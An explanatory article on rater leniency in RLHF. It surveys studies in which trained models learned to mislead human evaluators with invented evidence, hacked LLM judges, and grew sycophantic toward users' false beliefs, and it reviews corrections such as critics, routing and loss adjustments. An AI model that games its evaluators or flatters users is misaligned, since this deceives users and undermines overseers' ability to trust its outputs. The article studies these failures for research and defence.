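| 1 | 62% | 43% |
| 5 | 92% | 18% |
| 10 | 99% | 5% |

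When raters prefer the wrong answer 57% of the time, a model trained on their preferences at a pressure of 10 gives that answer 95% of the time.

Whether rewarding polish is an error depends on the raters' role. Coyne distinguishes raters who extend the designers' own judgments, raters who provide evidence about facts or community views, and raters who have some authority to decide how a system should behave. Representative raters with that authority might legitimately decide that polish matters. But on factual questions, their verdicts serve as evidence, so approving a wrong answer because it reads well is a mistake.

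### What happened to human evaluators in 2024

In 2024, Wen and colleagues tested how RLHF affects human evaluators, using models with about 7 billion parameters, small by current standards. In the question-answering task, the model read a story, chose between two answers and argued for its choice. One reward model had learned from individual human verdicts on such arguments, and another from pairwise preferences on Chatbot Arena. For programming, the researchers had too few human verdicts to train a reward model, so they rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests. This imitated their evaluators, who wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program.

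Thirty-five freelancers judged the answers to the questions, and 10 students judged the programs. They saw outputs from before and after training without knowing which was which. The false-approval rates cover only items that both versions of the model got wrong. The likelihood ratios are based on an assumed 95% approval rate for good answers.

| Task and reward | Rise in overall approval | False-approval rate before RLHF | After RLHF | Likelihood ratio of an approval before | After |
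|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, individual verdicts | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% | 2.3 | 1.5 |
| Questions, pairwise preferences | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% | 2.0 | 1.4 |
| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% | 3.2 | 2.0 |

Pairwise labels gave no visible protection, since false approvals rose by about 24 points with either kind of label. With pairwise labels, correctness fell by 1.8 points, according to the figures in *The Policy Cliff* (2025).

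The 95% assumption is generous to the evaluators. In the individual-verdict case, they misjudged 58.5% of all outputs after training, which is worse than random guessing. If about half of the outputs were correct, an approval had become slight evidence that the answer was wrong.

Evaluators tried at least as hard when judging the trained model, using the full three minutes on each question and spending slightly longer on the programs. But the trained model invented more convincing evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers. Its programs were harder to read, and wrong ones could pass every test an evaluator wrote. When the researchers instead rewarded true correctness, the false-approval rate rose much less, which suggests that the flawed reward caused most of the increase.

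### Did the setup make honesty impossible?

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll argue in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* that flaws in the setup produced much of the effect. During training, the code cut the stories from an average of about 5,000 tokens (word fragments) to a few hundred. For 86% to 88% of the questions, the remaining text was not enough to determine the answer. The reward models received none of the story. The language model therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly, and the reward models could only reward arguments that sounded right.

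Chandna and colleagues reran the version with pairwise preferences. With the original setup, reward again rose but correctness did not. They then gave both models the full stories, switched to a newer language model, and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. When they kept the newer model and prompts but cut the stories again, accuracy stayed close to chance, so access to the full stories accounts for much of the improvement.

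Wen and colleagues replied that limited information was part of the design, because real raters often lack time to check a long source. That reasonably describes some rating work, but their paper presented the pipeline as standard and did not mention the cut stories.

The critique makes the 2024 numbers a less reliable estimate of what ordinary RLHF does. It does not show that false approvals would have stayed constant in a better setup, because Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human evaluation. A model can give more correct answers and still make its remaining mistakes harder to spot. They also tested only one of the three settings and did not retrain a model on the programming task, where the truncation affected about a third of the problems.

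### AI judges show the same pattern

*Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) avoids the problem of missing information, though with AI judges instead of people. Wang trained two small language models to solve school math problems, with an LLM judge's verdict as the reward. Both the model and the judge saw the whole problem, but the judge did not see the correct answer. The models could already solve 33% and 61% of the held-out problems.

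The table shows four of the 12 combinations. Wang set each judge's threshold so that the judge initially accepted 80% of correct answers. The last column gives the highest likelihood ratio possible after training, assuming the judge accepts every correct answer.

| Judge / trained model (parameters) | Judge's false-approval rate before and late in training | Model's accuracy before and after | Likelihood ratio before | Highest possible late in training |
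|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 1B / 0.5B | 43% → 99% | 33% → 2% | 1.9 | 1.0 |
| Qwen 3B / 0.5B | 27% → 86% | 33% → 25% | 3.0 | 1.2 |
| Qwen 7B / 0.5B | 16% → 47% | 33% → 33% | 5.0 | 2.1 |
| Qwen 7B / 1.5B | 22% → 54% | 61% → 61% | 3.7 | 1.9 |

A stronger judge reduced the damage but did not prevent it. When Wang rewarded correct answers directly, the 1.5B model's accuracy rose by 5.4 points, so a better reward could have improved that model. The 0.5B model showed no clear gain even when correct answers were rewarded directly, so its flat accuracy under the judges is weaker evidence against them.

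Not every judging error leads to this. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of training with automatic checkers, reports that errors the trained model cannot exploit behave much like random noise. In one experiment it covers, judges at most 81% accurate left the model worse than before training, while judges at least 92% accurate improved it. Those cutoffs are unlikely to apply everywhere, because a rare error that a model can easily reproduce may do more harm than a common one it cannot predict.

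### Why old error rates mislead

Every correction for leniency depends on raters' error rates on a particular set of answers. *No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of automatic checkers for robots, makes the same point about calibration: training against a checker changes the data the checker later receives.

Suppose a calibrated model gives an answer a 30% chance of being good, and a rater approves it. By Bayes' rule, the approval raises that probability to 50% at the false-approval rate from before training, 41.0%. At the later rate of 65.1%, the probability should rise to only 38%.

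The error in an estimated pass rate can be larger. Suppose half the answers are good both before and after training, and raters approve 95% of the good ones each time. If the share of bad answers they approve rises from 41% to 65%, overall approval rises from 68% to 80%, although the quality has not changed.

| Method, using error rates from before training | Estimated share of good answers after training |
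|---|---|
| Rogan-Gladen correction | 72% |
| Subtracting the old net error of 18 points | 62% |
| True share | 50% |

A developer would report an improvement of 12 or 22 points that never happened. To avoid this, the developer needs experts to judge a new sample from the current version of the model, and should replace the raters' old error rates with their error rates on that sample. If there are several rounds of training, each round needs its own sample. If the calibrated model has been given only the old answers, its probabilities also need to be checked again.

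### How training amplifies sycophancy

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to endorse a user's beliefs even when they are false. It can result from uneven leniency, when raters are more lenient toward answers that agree with them, just as they may be toward polished answers.

Shapira and colleagues analyze prompts in which the user holds a false belief. Only comparisons between an answer that agrees with the user and an answer that corrects the user can teach a reward model to favor one kind over the other. Their bias statistic is therefore

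*B* = average of log(chance that raters prefer the agreeing answer / chance that they prefer the correcting answer)

over such pairs. If the polished wrong answer in the earlier example is also the one that agrees with the user, *B* is 0.3.

A positive *B* leads to more sycophancy under three conditions:

- The Bradley-Terry model describes the raters' choices well. Agreeing answers then receive a higher average reward exactly when *B* is positive. If the fit is imperfect, *B* must exceed a margin that grows with the misfit.
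- Optimization pressure is weak enough for average rewards to determine the direction of the change.
- The original model sometimes agrees and sometimes corrects. If it almost always corrects the user, there are few agreeing answers to amplify.

*B* can be negative even when raters prefer the agreeing answer most of the time. If they prefer it 60% of the time in each of nine pairs but only 1% of the time in a tenth, *B* is −0.09, because the one strong rejection outweighs the nine mild preferences.

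Strong optimization can also increase the share of agreeing answers when weak optimization would reduce it. Suppose every correcting answer has a reward of 0.5, while 90% of agreeing answers have a reward of 0 and 10% have a reward of 2. Agreeing answers have a lower average reward. If they start at 50% of the model's output, an optimization pressure of 0.5 reduces them to 48%, but a pressure of 3 raises them to 90% because training concentrates on the few with the highest reward.

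Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest penalty on agreement that prevents an increase, which in this example is 0.74 at a pressure of 3. Applying the penalty requires a reliable way to detect agreement and identify mistaken users, and the researchers did not test it in training.

Researchers tested whether a reward model's scores predict sycophancy. For each prompt, they generated 64 answers that endorsed a user's mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with public reward models. The answers endorsing the mistake had the higher average score on about 30% to 40% of prompts. Generating more answers and keeping the highest-scoring one increased sycophancy on those prompts and reduced it on the rest.

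*One Bias After Another* (2026) tested five reward models on questions they had originally judged correctly. When a user suggested a wrong answer, the models switched to it 12% to 87% of the time, depending on the model and the test. This result supports the part of the theory that connects rewards to behavior. It does not show that biased raters caused the rewards, because a reward model that can't identify the correct answer might favor the user's suggestion even if its raters were unbiased.

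### How much do raters prefer agreement?

Agreement is often appropriate, so a preference for it is not always leniency. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) used an LLM to grade how strongly the answers in three human preference datasets validated users' claims. The gap in the table is the share of comparisons in which raters preferred the more validating answer, minus the share in which they preferred the less validating one.

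| Dataset | Gap, all claims | Gap, valid factual claims | Gap, invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | +10.6 points | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | +8.6 points | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | +1.5 points | +4.1 | −2.3 |

The strongest evidence of leniency comes from Chatbot Arena, where people vote on answers to their own prompts. In HH-RLHF and Community Alignment, raters preferred validation more when the claim was valid, as they should. This difference fits a conjecture by Shapira and colleagues that people who write the prompts are more likely to reward agreement with their own mistakes. But nobody has tested the conjecture directly. The datasets also differ in their participants, prompts and instructions, and the more validating answers may have been better in other ways.

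Bhattacharjee and colleagues also trained a small model with AI judges. They chose values, such as supportiveness, that seemed likely to encourage sycophancy. Inappropriate agreement was only about 3 points higher when the judges' instructions emphasized these values than when they suppressed them.

Larger failures have happened in deployed systems. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) describes how OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because the model had become too flattering. Chandna and colleagues attribute misleading behavior in deployed systems to training on users' reactions, but caution that paid annotators' labels may have different effects.

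### Do tired or distressed raters bias the labels?

A rater's leniency may change during the work. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, propose that raters under sustained strain come to prefer answers that offer immediate and unconditional emotional validation. If a fraction *f* of the labels comes from raters in this state, and the state raises their preference for such answers by *δ*, the average preference rises by

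*f* × *δ*

With *f* = 20% and *δ* = 15 points, a 50% preference becomes 53%, and the learned reward difference changes by 0.12. At an optimization pressure of 10, this would raise the validating answer's share from 50% to about 77%.

The arithmetic is sound, and collecting more labels under the same conditions would not remove the shift. If raters at the same company share the strain, their errors are also correlated, which makes the shift harder to measure precisely but does not change its average size. But the figures of 20% and 15 points are only illustrative. The evidence of psychological strain comes mainly from content moderation, and Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk present no data showing that strain changed any preference label. Their planned pilot would test a way of measuring emotional style in models' answers, but it could not show that raters' strain caused that style.

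Other studies have measured changes in raters over time, though not this effect:

- In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026), three annotators tended to give longer runs of identical labels as the work went on. The average run grew from about 1.4–1.5 labels to 1.7–1.9, and agreement fell most steeply in the later batches.
- *Minority Reports* (2025) reports that workers' accuracy varied with how long they had worked without rest.
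- In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), two people labeled whether phrases in research papers were annoying. One person's rate for recent papers rose from 5.6% to 10.0% between batches labeled on different days, but stayed flat within each batch. The other's was flat after the first fifth of the work.

None of these studies measured the effect on a reward model. *Improving annotator selection in Active Learning* (2025) found no published figure for how much fatigue worsens performance on particular tasks, so its simulation assumed one.

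A change in a rater's overall leniency from one day to the next would largely cancel out in pairwise comparisons, because the rater judges both answers in the same state. The proposal therefore depends on the narrower claim that strain makes raters favor one kind of answer over another. Researchers could test this by giving raters the same pairs at the start and end of a shift, in random order, and checking whether their preference for validating answers changes.

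## Combining human and AI labels in annotation

Developers can try to remove leniency from their labels before a reward model learns it. The table compares four ways to use a model's judgment in labeling.

| Design | What goes in | What settles a disagreement | What happens to leniency |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI criticism before rating | An answer and a model's list of its flaws | The rater | Shrinks if raters were missing flaws, but not if they were being kind |
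| Routing | An answer and a model's confidence in its own verdict | Nothing, because each item gets either a human or an AI label | Stays in the items that go to people |
| Correction in the loss | All the labels and the error rates of each source | A formula | Cancels out if the error rates are right |
| Expert review | Separate verdicts from a rater and a model | An expert | Survives where the model makes the same mistake |

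### AI criticism before the person rates

OpenAI's *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022) reported that people found flaws in summaries much more often when they could read a model's criticisms. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, extended the idea to computer code written by ChatGPT. They trained a critic called CriticGPT:

1. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into ChatGPT's code and described each one.
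2. The same contractors compared several critiques of the altered code, knowing which bug a good critique should mention.
3. The researchers used RLHF to train CriticGPT on these ratings.

Other contractors then reviewed code, either alone or starting from CriticGPT's comments, which they could delete, edit or add to. They had a median of five years' experience with the programming language and took about 50 minutes per answer. CriticGPT caught many more of the inserted bugs than people did on their own. The table covers naturally occurring bugs.

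| Reviewer | How often contractors preferred its critique to an unassisted person's | Thoroughness | Invented bugs and quibbles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person alone | – | Lowest | Fewest |
| CriticGPT alone | 62.8% | Higher | Most |
| Person with CriticGPT | 60.4% | About the same as CriticGPT | In between |

The people in these teams mainly removed false alarms. They did not make the critiques more thorough than CriticGPT's own, and the difference between 62.8% and 60.4% is within the margin of error.

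The test on natural bugs provides little evidence about shared leniency, because an earlier rater had already caught all of those bugs and the contractors who compared the critiques came from the same pool as the reviewers. The inserted bugs are better evidence because someone knew where they were, although they were harder to spot than natural ones.

In one experiment, contractors had 20 minutes to pick the correct one of two solutions to a difficult programming problem, without running any code. The right answer was known independently because the other solution had failed its tests. The critiques did not significantly help the contractors. McAleese and colleagues suspect that the critic also failed to find these bugs.

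Criticism leads the rater to reject more bad answers, but also more good ones. Suppose a critic points out a real flaw in 60% of bad answers and an invented flaw in 20% of good ones. When the rater in the running example was about to pass an answer, they would reject it instead 80% of the time if the critic pointed out a real flaw and 25% of the time if the flaw was invented.

| | Without criticism | With criticism |
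|---|---|---|
| Good answers passed | 95% | 90% |
| Bad answers passed | 40% | 21% |
| Likelihood ratio of a pass | 2.4 | 4.3 |
| Likelihood ratio of a rejection | 1/12 | 1/8 |

Because a pass is now stronger evidence and a rejection is weaker, anyone who combines the verdicts with a model's probabilities needs new error rates. The improvement would be smaller if the critic overlooked the same flaws as the rater.

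OpenAI said in *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) that it was starting to build such critics into its RLHF labeling. It also acknowledged that its raters sometimes mislabeled answers after reading about invented bugs.

How sensitive should a critic be? Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, describe OpenAI's later code reviewer and distinguish two uses. Automatic checks during training should catch as many mistakes as possible, even at the cost of false alarms. A reviewer that people read should raise fewer alarms, because people stop using a noisy tool. By their formula, a comment is worth showing only if

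chance it is right × cost saved > cost of checking it + chance it is wrong × cost of a false alarm

A critic for lenient raters falls between the two uses. These raters' main problem is missing flaws, which favors a sensitive critic, but a person still has to read every comment. Programmers changed their code after 52.7% of the OpenAI reviewer's comments, which suggests that many were useful. OpenAI's test of how many known problems the reviewer catches has the same limitation as the test on natural bugs, since it includes only problems that people had already found.

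### Routing items to people or a model

In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) tested routing at Google DeepMind on the task of deciding whether sentences written by Gemini models were accurate. For each sentence, an AI system searched the web and gave a verdict 50 times. The most common verdict became its answer, and the share of valid attempts that agreed became its confidence. If its confidence was above 62%, the researchers kept the AI's answer. Otherwise, they used the majority verdict of several people.

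| Method | Accuracy on 1,918 sentences |
|---|---|
| Individual people | 75.1% |
| Majority of people | 80.6% |
| AI alone | 87.7% |
| Routing | 89.3% |
| Routing, with people shown the AI's evidence | 91.3% |

Only 280 sentences went to people. On those, people's majority vote was right 71.3% of the time and the AI was right 60.5% of the time. The researchers chose the 62% threshold from results on the same sentences, so the 1.6-point gain from routing alone is probably slightly too high. But they scored everything against separate labels from high-quality raters, so the test measured more than agreement with the participants.

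The effect of AI help depended on what people were shown. When they saw only the AI's search results and selected quotations, their individual accuracy rose from 71.3% to 79.3% on sentences the AI had judged correctly and did not fall on those it had judged incorrectly. When they also saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts, they copied more of its mistakes. In a later round, after the pool of raters had gained practice, the search results and quotations no longer helped, and showing the AI's full reasoning, verdicts and confidence made people less accurate. A routing system therefore needs new measurements as its raters improve.

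Accuracy alone may not show how routing changes leniency. The next table applies routing to 10,000 answers, using the running example's rates and assuming that the rater and the discriminating model err independently. The model approves the half of the answers that it puts at 90% and rejects the half that it puts at 30%.

| Who labels the answers | Correct labels | Answers approved | Bad answers approved |
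|---|---|---|---|
| Model labels all | 8,000 | 5,000 | 500 |
| Rater labels all | 8,100 | 7,300 | 1,600 |
| Rater labels those at 30%, model the rest | 8,025 | 7,825 | 1,900 |
| Rater labels those at 90%, model the rest | 8,075 | 4,475 | 200 |

Routing by uncertainty would send the rater the answers at 30%, because the model is less sure of those. The final labels would then include more bad approvals than either judge would give alone. Sending the rater the answers at 90% gives nearly the same accuracy with about a tenth as many bad approvals, but it also rejects more good answers.

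### A router trained on AI labels

Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, choose comparisons for human review by looking for AI labels that do not fit the overall pattern:

1. GPT-4o labels every pair of answers.
2. A reward model learns from those labels.
3. The researchers sort the pairs by how strongly the reward model agrees with GPT-4o's label.
4. They reverse the labels with which it disagrees most strongly, and people label the next group.
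5. A new reward model learns from the human labels, each repeated four times by default, and from the AI labels with which the old one agreed strongly. The process then repeats.

On the HH-RLHF dataset, people supplied only 6% of the labels, and the reward model reached 89.6% accuracy, compared with 74.7% for GPT-4o. On a dataset of Reddit summaries, people supplied 7% of the labels, and accuracy rose from 78.8% to 88.0%.

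The researchers collected no new human labels for this experiment. They trained a reward model on all the original human labels, then reversed the labels that differed from the model's predictions, 25% in HH-RLHF and 20% in the summary data. The resulting labels served both as the human answers during training and as the truth in testing, so the simulated people never made a mistake.

This is a poor test for lenient raters. If most raters favored polished wrong answers, the reward model would learn that preference and could reverse the minority's correct labels. The test would then count the majority's lenient labels as correct.

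The researchers defend the reversals on the grounds that language models did better when trained on the reversed labels than on the original ones. Training on the reversed labels raised the win rate against a common baseline from 51.0% to 55.7% on HH-RLHF, and from 59.4% to 60.2% on the summaries. Claude 3.5 Sonnet judged the comparisons, so the evidence doesn't depend only on the original raters. The results show that the reversals helped on average, but not that they removed a shared bias.

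The router can also miss consistent errors, because it looks for AI labels that are inconsistent with other AI labels. If GPT-4o always chose the more polished answer, the reward model's scores would agree strongly with those labels, and the router would send almost none of them to a person.

In *Reducing Oracle Feedback with Vision-Language Embeddings for Preference-Based RL* (2026), a model labels comparisons first and passes the uncertain ones to a more expensive judge. For *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), human raters verified labels using software tools and help from language models, and those labels then guided large-scale AI labeling. If the verified labels are lenient, the AI labeling could spread that leniency to many more items.

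### Correcting the loss for random flips

Developers can also keep all the labels and correct the loss, the quantity that training minimizes. For a comparison, the ordinary loss is

*L*(A beats B) = −log(probability that the model gives to A winning)

Suppose each label has a chance *ε* of naming the wrong winner, whichever answer is better. *Provably Robust DPO* (2024) derives a corrected loss for direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. The same correction works for a reward model. As *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) writes it, when the label says that A beat B, the loss is

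[(1 − *ε*) × *L*(A beats B) − *ε* × *L*(B beats A)] / (1 − 2*ε*)

Suppose *ε* is 20%, A is truly better, and the model gives A a 70% chance of winning. With a correct label, the ordinary loss is 0.36. The corrected loss is 0.07 if the label is right and 1.49 if it is wrong. Since 80% of labels are right, the average corrected loss is 0.8 × 0.07 + 0.2 × 1.49 = 0.36, the same as the ordinary loss with perfect labels. At *ε* = 50%, the labels contain no information and the denominator is zero.

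Another approach applies the flips to the model's prediction instead. If the model gives A a probability *p* of winning, *Inducing Robustness in a 2 Dimensional Direct Preference Optimization Paradigm* (2025) writes the chance that the label favors A as

(1 − *ε*)*p* + *ε*(1 − *p*)

Training can then fit this number to the labels. With the right *ε* and enough data, the resulting loss leads to the right probabilities, even though it does not equal the clean loss on average.

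A single flip rate is the wrong correction for leniency. The rater in the running example errs on 19% of answers overall. If an analyst assumed that 19% of labels were flipped in each direction, the corrected share of good answers would be (0.73 − 0.19) / (1 − 0.38) = 87%, which is further from the true share of 60% than the uncorrected 73%.

### Correcting the loss for flips in one direction

Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CleanRM*, give a loss for pass-or-fail labels with separate error rates in each direction. It takes a simple form if raters never reject a good answer and pass a share *f* of the bad ones. Let *L*(good) be the loss if the answer's true label is good, and *L*(bad) the loss if it is bad. The corrected losses are then

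- for a pass: *L*(good)
- for a rejection: [*L*(bad) − *f* × *L*(good)] / (1 − *f*)

A pass counts as one good answer. If the rater wrongly passes a fraction *f* = 40% of bad answers, a rejection counts as 1.67 bad answers and −0.67 good ones. The additional 0.67 corrects for bad answers that the rater passed and that were therefore counted as good.

Given the running example's 600 good and 400 bad answers, this rater would pass 760 and reject 240. The corrected loss would count 760 − 0.67 × 240 = 600 good answers and 1.67 × 240 = 400 bad ones.

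If the rater also rejects 5% of good answers, the full formula counts each pass as 1.09 good answers and −0.09 bad ones, and each rejection as −0.73 good answers and 1.73 bad ones. With these weights, the running example's 730 passes and 270 rejections again give 600 good answers and 400 bad ones.

The correction works on average but can fail on individual answers. The loss for a rejected answer falls without limit as the model gives the answer a smaller chance of being good. A model that can memorize its training labels may lower its loss this way, so developers need to stop training early or limit how far the loss can fall.

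When labels come from several sources, each label gets the correction for its own source. AI labels may need a correction for leniency too. In one test that *Checking the Checkers* cites, an LLM accepted 33.6% of wrong answers to math problems and rejected 16.2% of right ones. Adding the corrected losses requires each source's error rates to be accurate for the kind of answer being judged but, unlike Bayes' rule, does not require the sources to err independently.

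### When the flip rate varies

A correction based on average error rates fails when leniency varies from answer to answer. Pan and colleagues therefore train a second network to estimate both error rates for each answer, using 5% of the original training labels as a clean sample. Training adjusts these estimates so that the corrected labels and the content of the answers, taken together, resemble the clean sample as closely as possible.

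The table shows what share of the variation in the clean test labels each reward model explained. A negative number means the model predicted the labels less accurately than always guessing their average would.

| Dataset | No correction | One flip rate for all answers and both directions | Separate rates for each answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer | −0.19 | 0.10 | 0.34 |
| UltraFeedback | 0.38 | 0.42 | 0.48 |
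| PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.80 |

Estimating the rates for each answer helped on all three datasets. However, the researchers created the errors by flipping labels in both directions, with probabilities that depended on another model's predictions, and real leniency may follow a different pattern. The "clean" labels were the datasets' original ones, so any leniency in them would count as correct.

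*Checking the Checkers* reports that one correction failed even with the true overall error rate when the wrong labels were a model's own wrong answers.

Some methods are designed to work without a clean sample. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) estimates a confusion matrix for each rater from the comparisons alone, much as the Dawid-Skene model does, and trains on the inferred winners. *RE-PO* (2025) keeps the estimated probabilities, so that doubtful labels count less. Like the Dawid-Skene model, both can fail when raters share a bias.

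### Weighting human and AI labels during training

Frankel, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *ABC-Align*, weight the sources instead of estimating flip rates. Training moves a model in small steps, and each step follows a gradient, the direction that reduces the loss fastest. Their method combines three gradients:

- one from human labels on a small set of items, with weight *a*;
- one from AI labels on many other items, with weight *b*;
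- one from AI labels on the same small set, with weight 1 − *a* − *b*.

With *a* = 1, this is prediction-powered inference applied to training. The AI labels reduce the noise, and the human labels alone determine where training leads on average. With *a* = 0 and *b* = 1, training uses only AI labels. In between, the method accepts some of the AI's bias in return for less noise. If there are very many AI labels, the best weight is

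*a* = *B*² / (*B*² + *S*/*n*)

where *B* is the difference between the average AI and human gradients, *n* is the number of human labels, and *S* measures the noise in the human gradient that the AI labels cannot explain. Frankel and colleagues report better results than earlier methods that combined the two kinds of labels, in tests on models with up to 3 billion parameters.

The formula treats the human labels as the truth. If people are lenient and the AI is accurate, *B* is large because of the people's errors, but the formula still gives the human labels more weight. Collecting more of these labels makes the problem worse, because if *a* is 50% with 100 human labels, it rises to 90% with 900. Developers with lenient raters should therefore use expert labels in the human role and treat the ordinary raters as another source of cheap labels.

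### Sending disagreements to experts

In this design, the rater and the model label every answer separately, and an expert decides some of the cases where they disagree. The table shows which cases contain the rater's mistakes, again assuming 10,000 answers and independent errors.

| Rater | Model's probability | Answers | Rater's mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | 90% | 4,475 | 200 (4%) |
| Pass | 30% | 2,825 | 1,400 (50%) |
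| Reject | 90% | 525 | 225 (43%) |
| Reject | 30% | 2,175 | 75 (3%) |

The answers that the rater passes and the model marks down contain 1,400 of the rater's 1,600 wrong passes. An expert who reviewed all of these answers would correct a mistake in half of them, compared with about one in five in a random sample. Reviewing disagreements in which the rater rejects the answer would uncover mistakes almost as often, but there are far fewer of these disagreements. The mistakes would also be wrong rejections, whereas the rater's known fault is leniency.

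Reviewing passes but not rejections can overcorrect. After the expert had settled the 2,825 cases, 59% of all answers would be marked as passes, slightly below the true 60%, because nobody had corrected the wrong rejections.

McAleese and colleagues tried something close to this on ChatGPT's training data. They ran CriticGPT on answers that a first rater had called "flawless", most of which were not about code. When CriticGPT reported a problem, another person reviewed the answer with the critique in view. In 24% of those cases, the reviewer agreed that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. When a second person rated "flawless" answers without critiques, 6% received a similarly poor rating.

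That difference comes partly from the critic's choice of answers and partly from the help it gave the reviewers. Some reviewers may also have accepted invented problems, because they were ordinary contractors and no expert checked their decisions. An expert who recorded a verdict before reading the critique would provide better evidence.

When a rater is known to err in one direction, the second rater should review the labels where that error occurs. A lenient rater passes work that should fail, so the passes need review. Rule-based checkers for math answers have the opposite fault, because they often reject correct answers over their format. *Checking the Checkers* describes TinyV, a method that uses a small model to recheck answers only when the rule rejects them. This raised the trained model's accuracy by 2.6 to 2.8 points and added 6% to the time per training step.

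An expert should not always have the final say. According to Coyne, designers can freely overrule raters whose job is to apply the designers' standards, but not raters with some authority to decide how a system should behave.

### Why some agreements need review

Disagreement review cannot find mistakes that the rater and the model share. In the earlier example of shared errors, the rater passes 90% of the bad answers that the model gives a 90% chance of being good. The agreed passes then include 450 bad answers instead of 200. The expert would see none of them, and a language model trained on these labels could learn to produce more answers with the same flaws.

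Having an expert check a random sample of agreed passes would reveal the problem. In a sample of 200, the expert would find about 9 bad answers if the errors were independent and about 19 in this example. Xu and colleagues include a small check of this kind in *RLTHF*. They ask people to label fewer than 0.1% of the pairs, chosen from those where the reward model agrees strongly with the AI's label. For HH-RLHF's 161,000 training pairs, that is at most about 160. A sample this small can reveal a badly misinstructed AI labeler, but it would easily miss a bias that affects only one or two percent of the agreements.

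The reviewers of the agreed cases also have to be experts, because the same lenient raters would probably approve most of the bad answers again.
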